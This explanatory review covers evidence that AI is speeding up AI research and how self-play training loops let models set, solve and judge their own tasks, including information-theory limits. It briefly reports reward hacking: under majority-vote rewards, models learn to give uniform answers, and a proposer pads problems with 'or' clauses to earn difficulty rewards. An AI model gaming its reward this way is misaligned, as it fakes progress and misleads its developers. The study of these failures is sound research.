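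Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public tests already measure them, so the agents had a score to improve, as they did in TasteVal. The experiment supports the idea that AI can run the cycle of proposing, training and measuring on its own, but only where someone has already decided what to measure.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up model development comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for this, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

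METR measured the pace with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. It compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
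| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that once unreleased internal models are included, progress can no longer be read as a single jump in ability followed by a return to the old rate. He points out that someone who looked only at the public models could still argue for that pattern.

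Factors other than AI could also cause a faster pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably played a part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. If the true rate is twice the old one, an 80% share means that progress without AI would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

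Outsiders can't check the most important part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence could be read in several ways. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. The public figures alone make a doubling plausible but don't establish it, and the 80% rests almost entirely on METR's judgement.

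If AI did double the pace, it must have multiplied the researchers' own work by far more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through a rough estimate. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning starts from the fact that better methods are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. For overall progress to double with computing power growing as before, methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,

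speed of finding better methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the speed of research with the same computing power therefore takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that about ten times the labour is needed today.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which is consistent with the gain needed for the doubling. But such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds them up. Cotra also assumes the square root. If experiments matter more than labour, the same doubling would require an even larger gain from AI, which would be harder to believe.

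Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for what it calls dramatic acceleration. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. At the start of November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from its current models. METR had gone further in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold.

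### Where research still waits for people

None of these systems makes its successor alone. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that the company counts Claude as leading a task if it can complete most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", under human supervision. The figure therefore covers work that Claude can do once someone has asked for it. Claude's share of the progress may differ from 26%, because companies will tend to hand over the easier tasks first.

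OpenAI described something similar the same month, a "research intern" that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. METR likewise found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff at Anthropic saw signs that it might soon.

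John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, explained why partial automation may disappoint. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel asked what technical obstacle would most likely be the reason if superintelligence had not arrived by 2036. Schulman answered that research gets held up where models are weaker, have worse judgement or can't check their own work well enough. He said a model may write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times more productive.

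Simple arithmetic supports him. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time, a model that writes it instantly can at most double the researcher's output, as long as the other half takes as long as before. If models take over 90% of the work, the limit is tenfold. The tasks that models can't take over therefore set the limit, and one of them may be judging which projects are worth the effort. Anthropic found the best model less reliable at this than experienced safety researchers.

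Running more copies doesn't necessarily remove the obstacle. In the same discussion, Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, described the common expectation that hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, each slightly better than any person, would overcome every bottleneck. But they would all need chips for their experiments. In TasteVal, the H100 chip accounted for up to $100 of the $282 cost of a run by Opus 5.5, even though the problems were small enough to fit on a single chip. As AI makes research labour cheaper, what gets done depends more on access to computing power. Copies of one model may also share blind spots, so a thousand of them could explore fewer approaches than a thousand people.

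*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study that gave agents a much less well-defined task than TasteVal did. Researchers took questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The agents had to design experiments to answer them, run the experiments and interpret the results, and the papers' human authors graded their work. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at the rest. They made poor use of feedback and continued with approaches that had plainly failed. The study dates from the summer, before Opus 5.5, and such results go out of date quickly. But it fits the pattern in TasteVal, where models lost much of their advantage when they weren't given a score to improve.

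Salvaggio also objects that METR's estimate rests on tests whose answers a computer can check, the kind of test RLVR trains models to do well on. METR agrees that the link to wider abilities is uncertain. The objection is weaker where the work of building AI is easy to check. For example, a faster training program saves the same amount of computing power whether or not its author has good judgement in other areas.

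Mistakes are harder to catch in research without such checks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-run safety research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither the agents nor their human supervisors notice. A company might then build its next model on a false result.

The acceleration is also weak evidence on whether reinforcement learning has a ceiling. METR saw separate data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, but its public report doesn't give figures for how much each has sped up. If most of Anthropic's recent gains came from better base models, they would be a good example of developers getting round the ceiling. If they came from more reinforcement learning on much the same base models, they might be evidence that the ceiling is far away or doesn't exist. TasteVal can't settle this either, because it tested finished models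 but not their base models.

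## Whether tasks a model sets itself keep teaching it

Once a model solves a problem on every attempt, it learns nothing more from that problem and needs new ones, most of which people have written so far. The first disagreement among the four views is whether a model can write its own. If it can, and if it keeps learning from them, training could continue for as long as a developer pays for the computing power. If it soon stops learning from them, its progress is limited again, because it can only practise on tasks it can write.

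Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments in which a model trains on tasks it sets itself. In most of them the model improved for a few rounds and then stalled or got worse, but in a few it kept improving for hundreds of training steps.

### How a model sets its own tasks

In the usual setup, one model or two copies of it play two roles. A proposer writes a task, and a solver attempts it several times. The attempts are judged, and reinforcement learning then updates both roles. The solver is rewarded for correct answers, while the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds.

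A proposer rewarded whenever the solver fails would write impossible tasks, and one rewarded whenever the solver succeeds would write trivial ones. Neither kind teaches the solver anything, because all of its rollouts on a task get the same reward. With eight rollouts per task, all eight get the same reward 43% of the time when the solver's success rate is 10% or 90%, but less than 1% of the time when it is 50%. Many systems therefore reward the proposer most for tasks that the solver gets right about half the time.

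R-Zero, a method from 2025, does this in the simplest way. As Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, its proposer earns

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

where p is the solver's estimated success rate. The reward is 1 when p is 0.5, and only 0.2 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. R-Zero also subtracts a penalty when a batch contains many similar questions.

Absolute Zero, another method from 2025, instead gives its proposer a reward of 1 − p, or nothing if p is exactly 0 or 1. The reward is 0.9 for a task with a 10% success rate and 0.5 for one with a 50% rate, which favours the hardest tasks that the solver can sometimes do. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods' rewards inside one system. The trained model averaged 43.6% on tests of mathematics and general reasoning with R-Zero's reward and 40.7% with Absolute Zero's. A third reward, which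 like R-Zero's peaks at a 50% success rate, did best with 44.9%.

### Absolute Zero

All the tasks in *Absolute Zero*, by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), are about short Python programs. Each involves a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out whichever part is missing. Suppose a program sorts a list and returns the second item, so that [5, 2, 9] gives 5. The solver might face any of these tasks:

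- Deduction: given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. Any list whose second-smallest item is 5 will do, such as [5, 1].
- Induction: given some pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description, write a program that also works on pairs the solver hasn't seen.

When the proposer writes a program and an input, the system runs them in Python to get the true output, so the proposer doesn't need to supply the answer. The system throws out programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different results on two runs. It also uses Python to check the solver's answers. The prompt for each new task includes a few of the proposer's old tasks and an instruction to write something different. The process started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

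The better of the two main versions started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised for code. Its average score on programming and mathematics tests rose from 40.2% to 50.4%, although the training used no human-written problems. Most of the gain came in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%. The best comparison model trained on human-written problems averaged 48.6%.

That comparison somewhat favors Absolute Zero, because the rival model started from the general-purpose version of Qwen rather than the coding version. When Absolute Zero also started from the general-purpose version, it reached only about 46.8%, so training on the rival's 57,000 human-written mathematics problems still worked better than training on self-written tasks. Among the models that started from the coding version, however, Absolute Zero led by about six points. At this scale, then, self-written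 tasks can produce results comparable to those from human-written tasks, but not clearly better.

The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to what happens after pretraining. The starting models had already learned Python, mathematics and English from human text, and how much they improved depended heavily on how well they had learned them. The same training added 13.2 points to the score of a coding model with 14 billion parameters but 5.7 to that of one with 3 billion. After about 200 steps, the smaller model also seemed to stop improving on the kinds of task it practised, while the larger ones continued to improve. Zhao and colleagues tested every model with a single attempt per problem, so their results can't show whether the training enabled the models to solve new problems or made them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve.

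### When a majority vote replaces the judge

R-Zero's questions are ordinary mathematics problems, and no program can work out the right answer to each new one. The solver therefore answers each question several times, and the method treats the most common answer as correct. This means the p in R-Zero's reward is the share of attempts that match the most common answer, whether or not that answer is right.

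In R-Zero, the proposer gets the highest reward for questions on which only about half of the solver's attempts agree, but the majority answer is less reliable on these questions than on ones where nearly all attempts agree. When the majority is wrong, training makes the solver more confident in the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues report that the accuracy of R-Zero's majority answers fell from 79% to 63%, and that the trained model got worse after three or four rounds.

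Other methods without an outside judge also bring early gains that then stall. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) describe a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that trained on labels derived from its own answers. Its average score rose from 45.3% to 50.6% by the third round, and later rounds barely raised it or lowered it slightly.

Wang and colleagues let R-Zero run for 15 rounds to see how such a loop ends. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters, and tested it on 500 competition problems with eight attempts at each:

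| Round | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 8 attempts | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

In the experiments behind the sharpening view, reinforcement learning made models more reliable on one attempt but sometimes reduced the variety of their solutions. Here the model ended up both less reliable on one attempt and less varied. By the last round, it found half as many ways to solve a problem as at the start of the table, and it solved far fewer problems even with eight tries.

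### Predicting the decline

Wang and colleagues think such loops fail when a new round of tasks and answers contains nothing that the previous round didn't. To measure this, they train a small separate language model, with 160 million parameters, on the text of one round. They then check how well it predicts the text of the next:

information gain of round t = L(round t) − L(round t − 1)

Here L is the average of −log(probability) per token under the small model, which has trained only on round t − 1. If the new text is as easy to predict as the old text, the gain is zero. If the small model captured the old round perfectly, the gain would equal

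KL(new ‖ old) + H(new) − H(old)

where KL measures how far the new round's distribution of text differs from the old one's, and H is entropy, a measure of variety. A round therefore scores well for being different from the last one and for being more varied.

The paper describes three phases. At first the gain is positive and accuracy rises. Then the gain approaches zero and accuracy levels off. If training continues, the gain stays near zero while the model practises solutions it can already produce, and accuracy falls. In the R-Zero run, the gain reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. The paper dates the start of the decline to round 9, which would give six rounds of warning, but its results show that accuracy had already fallen almost five points by round 8.

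The same pattern appeared in all six methods tested on this base model. The gain dropped below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping each run after two consecutive rounds below that threshold gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without the rule. Choosing the best stopping points with hindsight would have added less than a percentage point.

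The measure gives a useful warning of decline in loops of this kind, but all six runs declined within 15 rounds, so the experiment can't show how often it would give a false warning in a run that was going to keep improving. It also detects novelty, not usefulness, so a round of random text would score very well.

Absolute Zero, one of the six methods, has a reliable judge, yet it too improved, levelled off and declined. This is a problem for the self-play view, and it means wrong answers can't be the only reason these loops stop working.

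### Giving the proposer something to read

One remedy is to give the proposer material from outside the model. In SPICE, the proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer comes from the passage. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage. The correct answer therefore doesn't depend on a vote, and the proposer can ask about things the solver doesn't know.

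The questions became harder as training went on. At first, the proposer used a passage about the solar system to write a question about the diameter of the Moon, which the passage stated. Much later, it used the same passage to write one about a distant planet whose moon is the size of ours, orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers a star the size of the Sun. The solver had to find the distance to the star. Since the star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, it must also be about 400 times as far away, or 150 million km.

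SPICE raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 35.8% to 44.9% over 640 training steps. Liu and colleagues also ran two other methods on this model, and R-Zero reached 39.5% and Absolute Zero 40.7%. In a separate comparison, SPICE scored 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them. The 640 steps can't be compared directly with Wang and colleagues' 15 rounds, because a round in such methods usually contains many steps.

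SPICE shows that outside material helps, but the model still depends on human text. Every time the solver earns a reward for matching an answer from a document, it learns a little about what the document contains, so SPICE is partly a way of getting more out of human writing than ordinary pretraining does.

### Writing whole games

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later system by some of the same researchers, uses documents mainly as inspiration. Its proposer writes complete games as Python programs, which set up a situation, respond to each move and award points. The solver might have to guess a hidden word or run experiments to find an unknown quantity. In other versions of the training, it has to carry out a user's requests with simulated software tools.

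The proposer also writes a hint for each game, which should give the key idea without the answer. The solver plays with and without the hint, and part of the proposer's reward is

average score with the hint − average score without it

The part of the reward based on the hint is small for easy games, because the solver wins anyway, and for broken or impossible games, because the hint doesn't help. In one game from the main run, the hint raised the solver's average score by 0.35, from 0.30 to 0.65. The rest of the reward goes to games that the solver wins about 40% to 60% of the time. For each new game, the proposer can draw on a passage from 15,000 mathematics and science documents and on a memory of earlier games that were worth playing.

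Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in this way for 400 steps, then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The scores are averages over eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and puzzles, taken at each version's best point in training:

| Version | Best average score | When it peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 50.2% | – |
| Full system | 58.3% | Late in training |
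| No documents | 53.5% | About step 111 |
| No memory of earlier games | 53.2% | About step 111 |
| Fixed set of games written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0% | About step 175 |
| No memory, and no training of the proposer | 40.5% | Never beat the starting model |

Without documents, the proposer began to repeat itself, once writing the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. But documents alone were not enough. The version in the last row had them, and its games were as varied as the full system's, yet it left the model worse than before. The only difference between it and the version that scored 53.2% is that its proposer wasn't trained, so training the proposer added almost 13 points. Games from a stronger model couldn't replace a trained proposer either, because they couldn't change as the solver improved.

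The gains were largest on tests that resemble the games. Scores on some kinds of puzzle rose by 14 to 18 points, while scores on each of two years of AIME exams rose by about one point. The researchers also acknowledge that the proposer can't write games more complex than its base model can express.

### Richer feedback

A model can also learn faster from tasks it sets itself if it gets more information from each one. In *π-Play*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), the proposer writes questions by searching Wikipedia and keeps a record of the searches that led to each question. That record is roughly a solution in reverse. A second copy of the solver, the teacher, uses this record to show which next token it would favour at every point in the solver's answer. The solver learns from this guidance as well as from the usual right-or-wrong reward.

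The teacher improved training only when it saw the full record. With the full record, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 39.6% on seven question-answering tests. When the teacher saw only the final answer, the model averaged 37.7%, which was no better than training without a teacher. A comparison model trained on human-written questions averaged 38.0%.

But faster learning didn't ensure continued improvement. Another version of the model averaged 35.5% after the first round and 35.7% after both the second and third. Two larger or better-prepared models were still improving by about a point per round when the experiment ended after the third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that further rounds bring little or no improvement.

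*MM-Zero* (2026) is more encouraging. It trains a model that handles text and images without outside data, and its average accuracy rose from 50.7% to 54.1% over three rounds and then to 56.6% by the fifth. So not every closed loop peaks by the fourth round, but five rounds are too few to tell whether this one would have avoided the decline that Wang and colleagues observed.

### The longest run

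Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, used Lean to check proofs in an unusually long theorem-proving run. They tried to solve as many as possible of 3,323 problems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics, with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained extensively with reinforcement learning on Lean proofs.

For each unsolved problem, a proposer writes an easier, related one. The solver makes eight attempts at every original and new problem. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores each new problem on how relevant it is to the original and how simply it is stated. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by a difficulty score, so the reward is high only when both scores are high.

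The system was still solving new problems after 200 rounds and 6.3 million attempts. By then it had solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family could solve in four attempts at each. But the system, a smaller model, had made 1,600 attempts at every problem during training, which makes its lead less surprising.

The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is more informative. Training on the original problems alone left 1,346 of them unsolved after 4 million attempts. The self-play system solved almost 10% of these within 8 million attempts, progressing steadily from the start. However, it had twice as many attempts, and a second ordinary run might have solved a few of them by luck. This is still the best evidence in these experiments that tasks a model writes for itself can bring new problems within its practical support. The result fits the middle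 view, since the problems the model writes serve as steps towards the hard ones.

Progress was slowing, though, and the longest run seems to be heading for a limit. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the results, and it levels off at about 67% of the problems solved, compared with about 60% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The curve is only an extrapolation, and some of the remaining problems may be impossible because they were mistranslated into Lean.

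The researchers also removed parts of the system, and each version failed in a different way:

- When the proposer didn't see the unsolved problems and had no Guide, it wrote plenty of hard problems, but the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.
- When the proposer saw the unsolved problems but had no Guide, it learned to write long statements that joined many alternatives with "or". The share of such statements rose from under 10% to over 80%. They earned good rewards for difficulty but taught the solver less.
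- When the proposer didn't learn at all, the solver soon mastered everything it wrote.

A loop can also fail because of the solver. With one common training algorithm, the solver's answers became so uniform that it solved nearly every problem either always or never. The proposer was rewarded only for problems the solver solved some of the time, so it got almost no reward and stopped learning.

In theory such a loop can do much better. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network that links related theorems. They prove that if the network is well connected and the proposer moves through it by a suitable random walk, the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially. Their proof assumes that training on some theorems enables the solver to prove others nearby. Much of the disagreement between the four views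 is about this assumption. Even a large number of proved theorems could also include very few that anyone cares about. Proposers tend to drift towards needlessly complicated theorems, and Chen and Li address this part of the problem with a method that favours more varied ones.

### Starting from random weights

All the loops described so far start with a model trained on a large amount of human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) is a purer test of self-set tasks because it starts with two networks whose parameters are random. One network, the generator, writes short programs in a very simple programming language. The other, the learner, trains to predict each next byte of the programs' output, as in ordinary pretraining.

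Rewarding the generator for sequences that are hard to predict would fail, because random bytes are always hard to predict and teach nothing. Cowsik and colleagues instead use

reward = |g · (P × Δ)|

g is the gradient on the new sequence, which shows how the learner's parameters affect its error on that sequence. Δ is the change in those parameters over roughly the second half of training so far, and P adjusts for the size of the training steps. The reward is high when the learner can learn more from a sequence in ways it has already been improving. A sequence the learner has mastered gives a gradient near zero, and random bytes give a gradient that has little to do with its recent progress, so both earn little reward.

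The learner never trained on natural data, but it got better at predicting text, images, speech, music and DNA as the researchers used more computing power. Its error followed the formula

error = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is computing power, E is the level at which improvement would end, and A and α are constants. For most kinds of data, α was similar to the values that others have found when training directly on that kind of data. The learner could also pick up some simple rules from examples. After it saw enough of them, it reversed strings of characters with almost perfect accuracy.

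The generator mattered as well as the programming language. Programs chosen at random led to much slower progress. Self-play produced a program for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, by round 512, while random choice would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds. The researchers then trained new, smaller learners on programs from different stages of the run. Those trained on later programs learned more and predicted text, sound and images better, so the generator's programs had kept getting more useful for training.

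This is good evidence that self-set tasks can teach a network something it didn't get from people. But the largest networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, less than 1/250 as many as Absolute Zero's main model. Cowsik and colleagues also used real text and DNA to choose some training settings, though not to train the networks. Data from artificial grammars worked better than self-play for predicting text and code. General skill at spotting patterns such as copying, repetition and nesting transfers, but no amount of this training could teach a network who won an election or how a particular protein folds.

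### What keeps a loop going

A reliable judge and tasks of the right difficulty are not enough to keep a model improving. Absolute Zero had both and still declined in the test by Wang and colleagues. SPADE, when run without documents, had automatically scored games and a proposer that learned to adjust their difficulty, but its performance peaked about a quarter of the way through training. The Lean system had a perfect proof checker, but its new tasks were useless without the unsolved problems and the Guide.

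In the language-model loops that lasted longest, something outside the model's own output also influenced what the tasks were about. SPICE and SPADE used documents, and the Lean system used problems that people had already chosen. A proposer that is given only its own earlier work tends to return to the kinds of task that have earned rewards before, and the solver eventually has nothing left to learn from them. The best explanation for why some loops lasted longer is therefore that they had a supply of new subject matter that didn't narrow as the model did. The experiments vary too much in models, tests and length to prove this, but the comparisons within SPADE and the Lean system support it.

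The new material doesn't have to come from people. The networks that started from random weights had no documents, but the researchers kept the generator close to random programs and regularly altered its successful ones, which may have had the same effect. For large language models, human writing is still the source that has worked. This partly supports the sharpening view, since the most durable loops still depend on outside material. But the amounts are small. SPADE used 15,000 documents, and the Lean system used 3,323 problems without their solutions. If a few thousand human-written starting points can support hundreds of training steps, developers are unlikely to run out of them soon.

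## Where the correcting signal comes from

Models that set their own tasks kept learning longest when the subject matter came from outside the model. A model also needs a signal that separates its good attempts from its bad ones, and the four views differ on how much of that signal it can supply itself. According to a well-known argument from information theory, a model cannot supply any signal that would take it past what people know. The mathematics is correct, but it applies to fewer cases than people often suppose.

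### The argument from information

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose someone flips a fair coin where you can't see it, and a witness who is right 90% of the time tells you the result. The report provides about 0.53 of the 1 bit you need to be certain. Copying the report a thousand times, or thinking hard about it, can't add information about the coin. A second report from an equally reliable witness who makes independent mistakes raises the total to about 0.74 bits.

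The data-processing inequality is the general rule. If X can affect Z only by way of Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

For a language model, the argument goes as follows:

1. Let M be a fact about the world, such as whether a new alloy will crack under load, and let D be all the human text the model has learned from.
2. If the model then trains only on its own outputs, whatever it later produces, Y, depends on M only by way of D. Random sampling changes nothing, because the random numbers have no connection with M.
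3. By the inequality, I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D), however many rounds of training there are.
4. Going beyond human knowledge requires information about the world that D lacks.
5. So a model that trains only on its own outputs can't go beyond human knowledge.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, accept the inequality but rest more of their case on a simpler point about imitation. If a new model R trains to match text written by an old model Q, its expected loss is

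H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ R)

The first term, the entropy of the old model's text, doesn't depend on R. The second term is smallest when R equals Q, so perfect training reproduces the old model. Any improvement has to come from something other than imitation, such as a filter that keeps the better outputs.

Zenil and colleagues call their thesis "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem", but their subtitle is much bolder: "Self-improvement and Singularity Are Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis". By symbolic model synthesis they mean building and testing explicit structures such as programs, equations or causal models, and a neural network that does this counts. They also write that leading developers already use such methods, and name Fable and Astra as examples. Their conclusion therefore applies to a model that only imitates its own text, and no leading company trains its models that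 way.

### What a model can work out from what it has

Step 2 fails when anything outside the model affects training. If the model proposes an alloy and a laboratory tests a sample, the result depends directly on M and can add information that was not in D.

Proof checkers and program runs are less straightforward. A proof checker follows fixed rules that the model may already have read, so its verdict needn't contain new information in the technical sense. It can still correct the model because it applies those rules more reliably than the model does. Step 4 is the problem here, because a person or a machine can go beyond human knowledge without new information about the world.

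Chess is the clearest case. The rules fit on a few pages, and they determine which moves are best in every position. Someone who has just read them has all the information needed to work out the best moves, but still plays badly. Getting better takes computation, which the inequality doesn't limit. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and no human games, and through computation it became stronger than every human player.

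Zenil and colleagues make the same distinction with a list of n entries that are all 0 except for a single 1. The full list shows exactly where the 1 is, but a reader with time to check only b entries learns on average

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b) bits

With 1,024 entries, that is 5.5 bits after checking half the list and 10 bits after checking all of it, even though the list never changed. Human writing is like a much longer list, and nobody has read more than a tiny part of it. A model could reach new conclusions by combining facts from papers that no single person had read together, without violating information theory.

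So the argument rules out only a little. Self-training cannot reveal the result of an experiment that nobody has run, unless known facts already imply it.

Zenil and colleagues also concede that the outside signal can be small. Suppose each new model is a mixture of the old one and an outside source, with the outside share falling from 1/2 in the first round to 1/3, 1/4 and so on. After 99 rounds the share is down to 1%, but only 1% of the original error remains. If the share falls faster, through 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, half the error is never removed. They say self-play and theorem proving fit their argument, because the rules of the game or the proof checker stay fixed outside the model even if the share of human-written text approaches zero. They think the real difficulty arises in an intelligence explosion, where the system would have to improve its own standards of judgement as well as its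 answers.

### Checking an answer and producing one

If a model can recognise good answers more reliably than it produces them, it can improve for a while on its own judgement. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage as the generation-verification gap. A model answers a question many times, judges its own answers and keeps the ones it rates well. Then

gap = accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers

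As an invented example, suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and it accepts 70% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. About 54% of the accepted answers are correct, a gap of 14 points, and a model trained to imitate them could gain about that much. If it accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero and the model would gain nothing from the training. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement. In this example it is 14/60, or about 23%.

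They measured the gap for base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on 1,320 school word problems and 5,000 competition problems. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. Depending on the method, it labelled an answer correct or incorrect, reasoned about it and scored it out of ten, or compared answers in a knockout tournament.

The smallest or least trained models, including Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, had no gap under nearly every method, even though they solved some of the problems. Medium and large models always had one when they reasoned before judging. With the better methods, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute, so better base models are also better at correcting themselves.

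Most models also showed no gap on questions that depend on looking up facts, as we would expect from the information argument. A model can check a sum by computation alone, but if it never learned the date of a battle, it can't find the date by inspecting its own guesses.

Where the gap existed, it fell to zero within a few rounds of self-training, and no more slowly in larger models. This would make sense if a model tends to judge the same answer the same way each time. After the first round, most of what it writes is text it already approves of, so a second round of filtering removes very little and leaves in the wrong answers it can't recognise. Song and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens and used models from 2024 or earlier, so today's reasoning models may well get further before this happens. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026)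 reviews later systems and describes the same early levelling-off. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent that rewrites its own code, relies on outside tests to decide which rewrites to keep.

### When the model is its own judge

The simplest way for a model to reward itself is by majority vote, treating its most common answer as correct, as R-Zero does. According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), this keeps working only if the vote is more accurate than a single attempt in every round.

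Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 30% of the time. The right answer usually wins the vote, and training makes it more common still. On another question the percentages are reversed, and training gradually removes the right answer, which the model used to give 30% of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under this reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer to a question converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

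Suppose training on one question didn't affect the model's answers to others. A model that is right on 45% of single attempts, and whose most likely answer is right on 60% of questions, would then improve to exactly 60% and stop. All of the gain would come from sharpening, with the model as its own verifier. On the other 40% of questions, the model would permanently lose any chance it had of answering correctly.

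Real training can end much worse than that, because training on one question affects the model's answers to others. A model that learns to give the same answer to every question earns the full reward, since its answers always match. This is reward hacking, where a system earns its reward without doing the task. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a sharp decline of this general kind in three Qwen models trained on majority votes. A variant that also used rephrased versions of each question stayed stable, presumably because a bad habit is less likely to produce the majority answer for both wordings. R-Zero also declined.

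It is hard to tell how much of the early improvement comes from the votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that some gains in this kind of training have come from rewards unrelated to the right answer, or from test problems that had leaked into the pretraining data. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, such as solutions to an equation. Two research plans will almost never match exactly, so the method in this form is of little use for most work outside mathematics.

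### Learning from a poor signal

In many fields, the signal from outside the model is scarce or often wrong. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how much reinforcement learning can do with such a signal in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and puzzles about graphs, and weakened the supervision by using very few problems, labeling some problems with wrong answers, or replacing the correct answers with signals from the model itself.

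These are results for models trained on just eight mathematics problems and tested on 500 others:

| Model | Step at which the training reward levelled off | Gain on the test by then |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points |

The Llama model mastered its eight problems fastest but learned the least from them. Rahman and colleagues found that it often reached a correct answer through steps that didn't support it, so it was memorising answers instead of learning methods. Its attempts were more varied than those of the Qwen models, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain the difference. When half or more of the mathematics labels were wrong, its test scores got worse but its training reward still rose almost as fast, apparently because it had memorised the wrong answers too.

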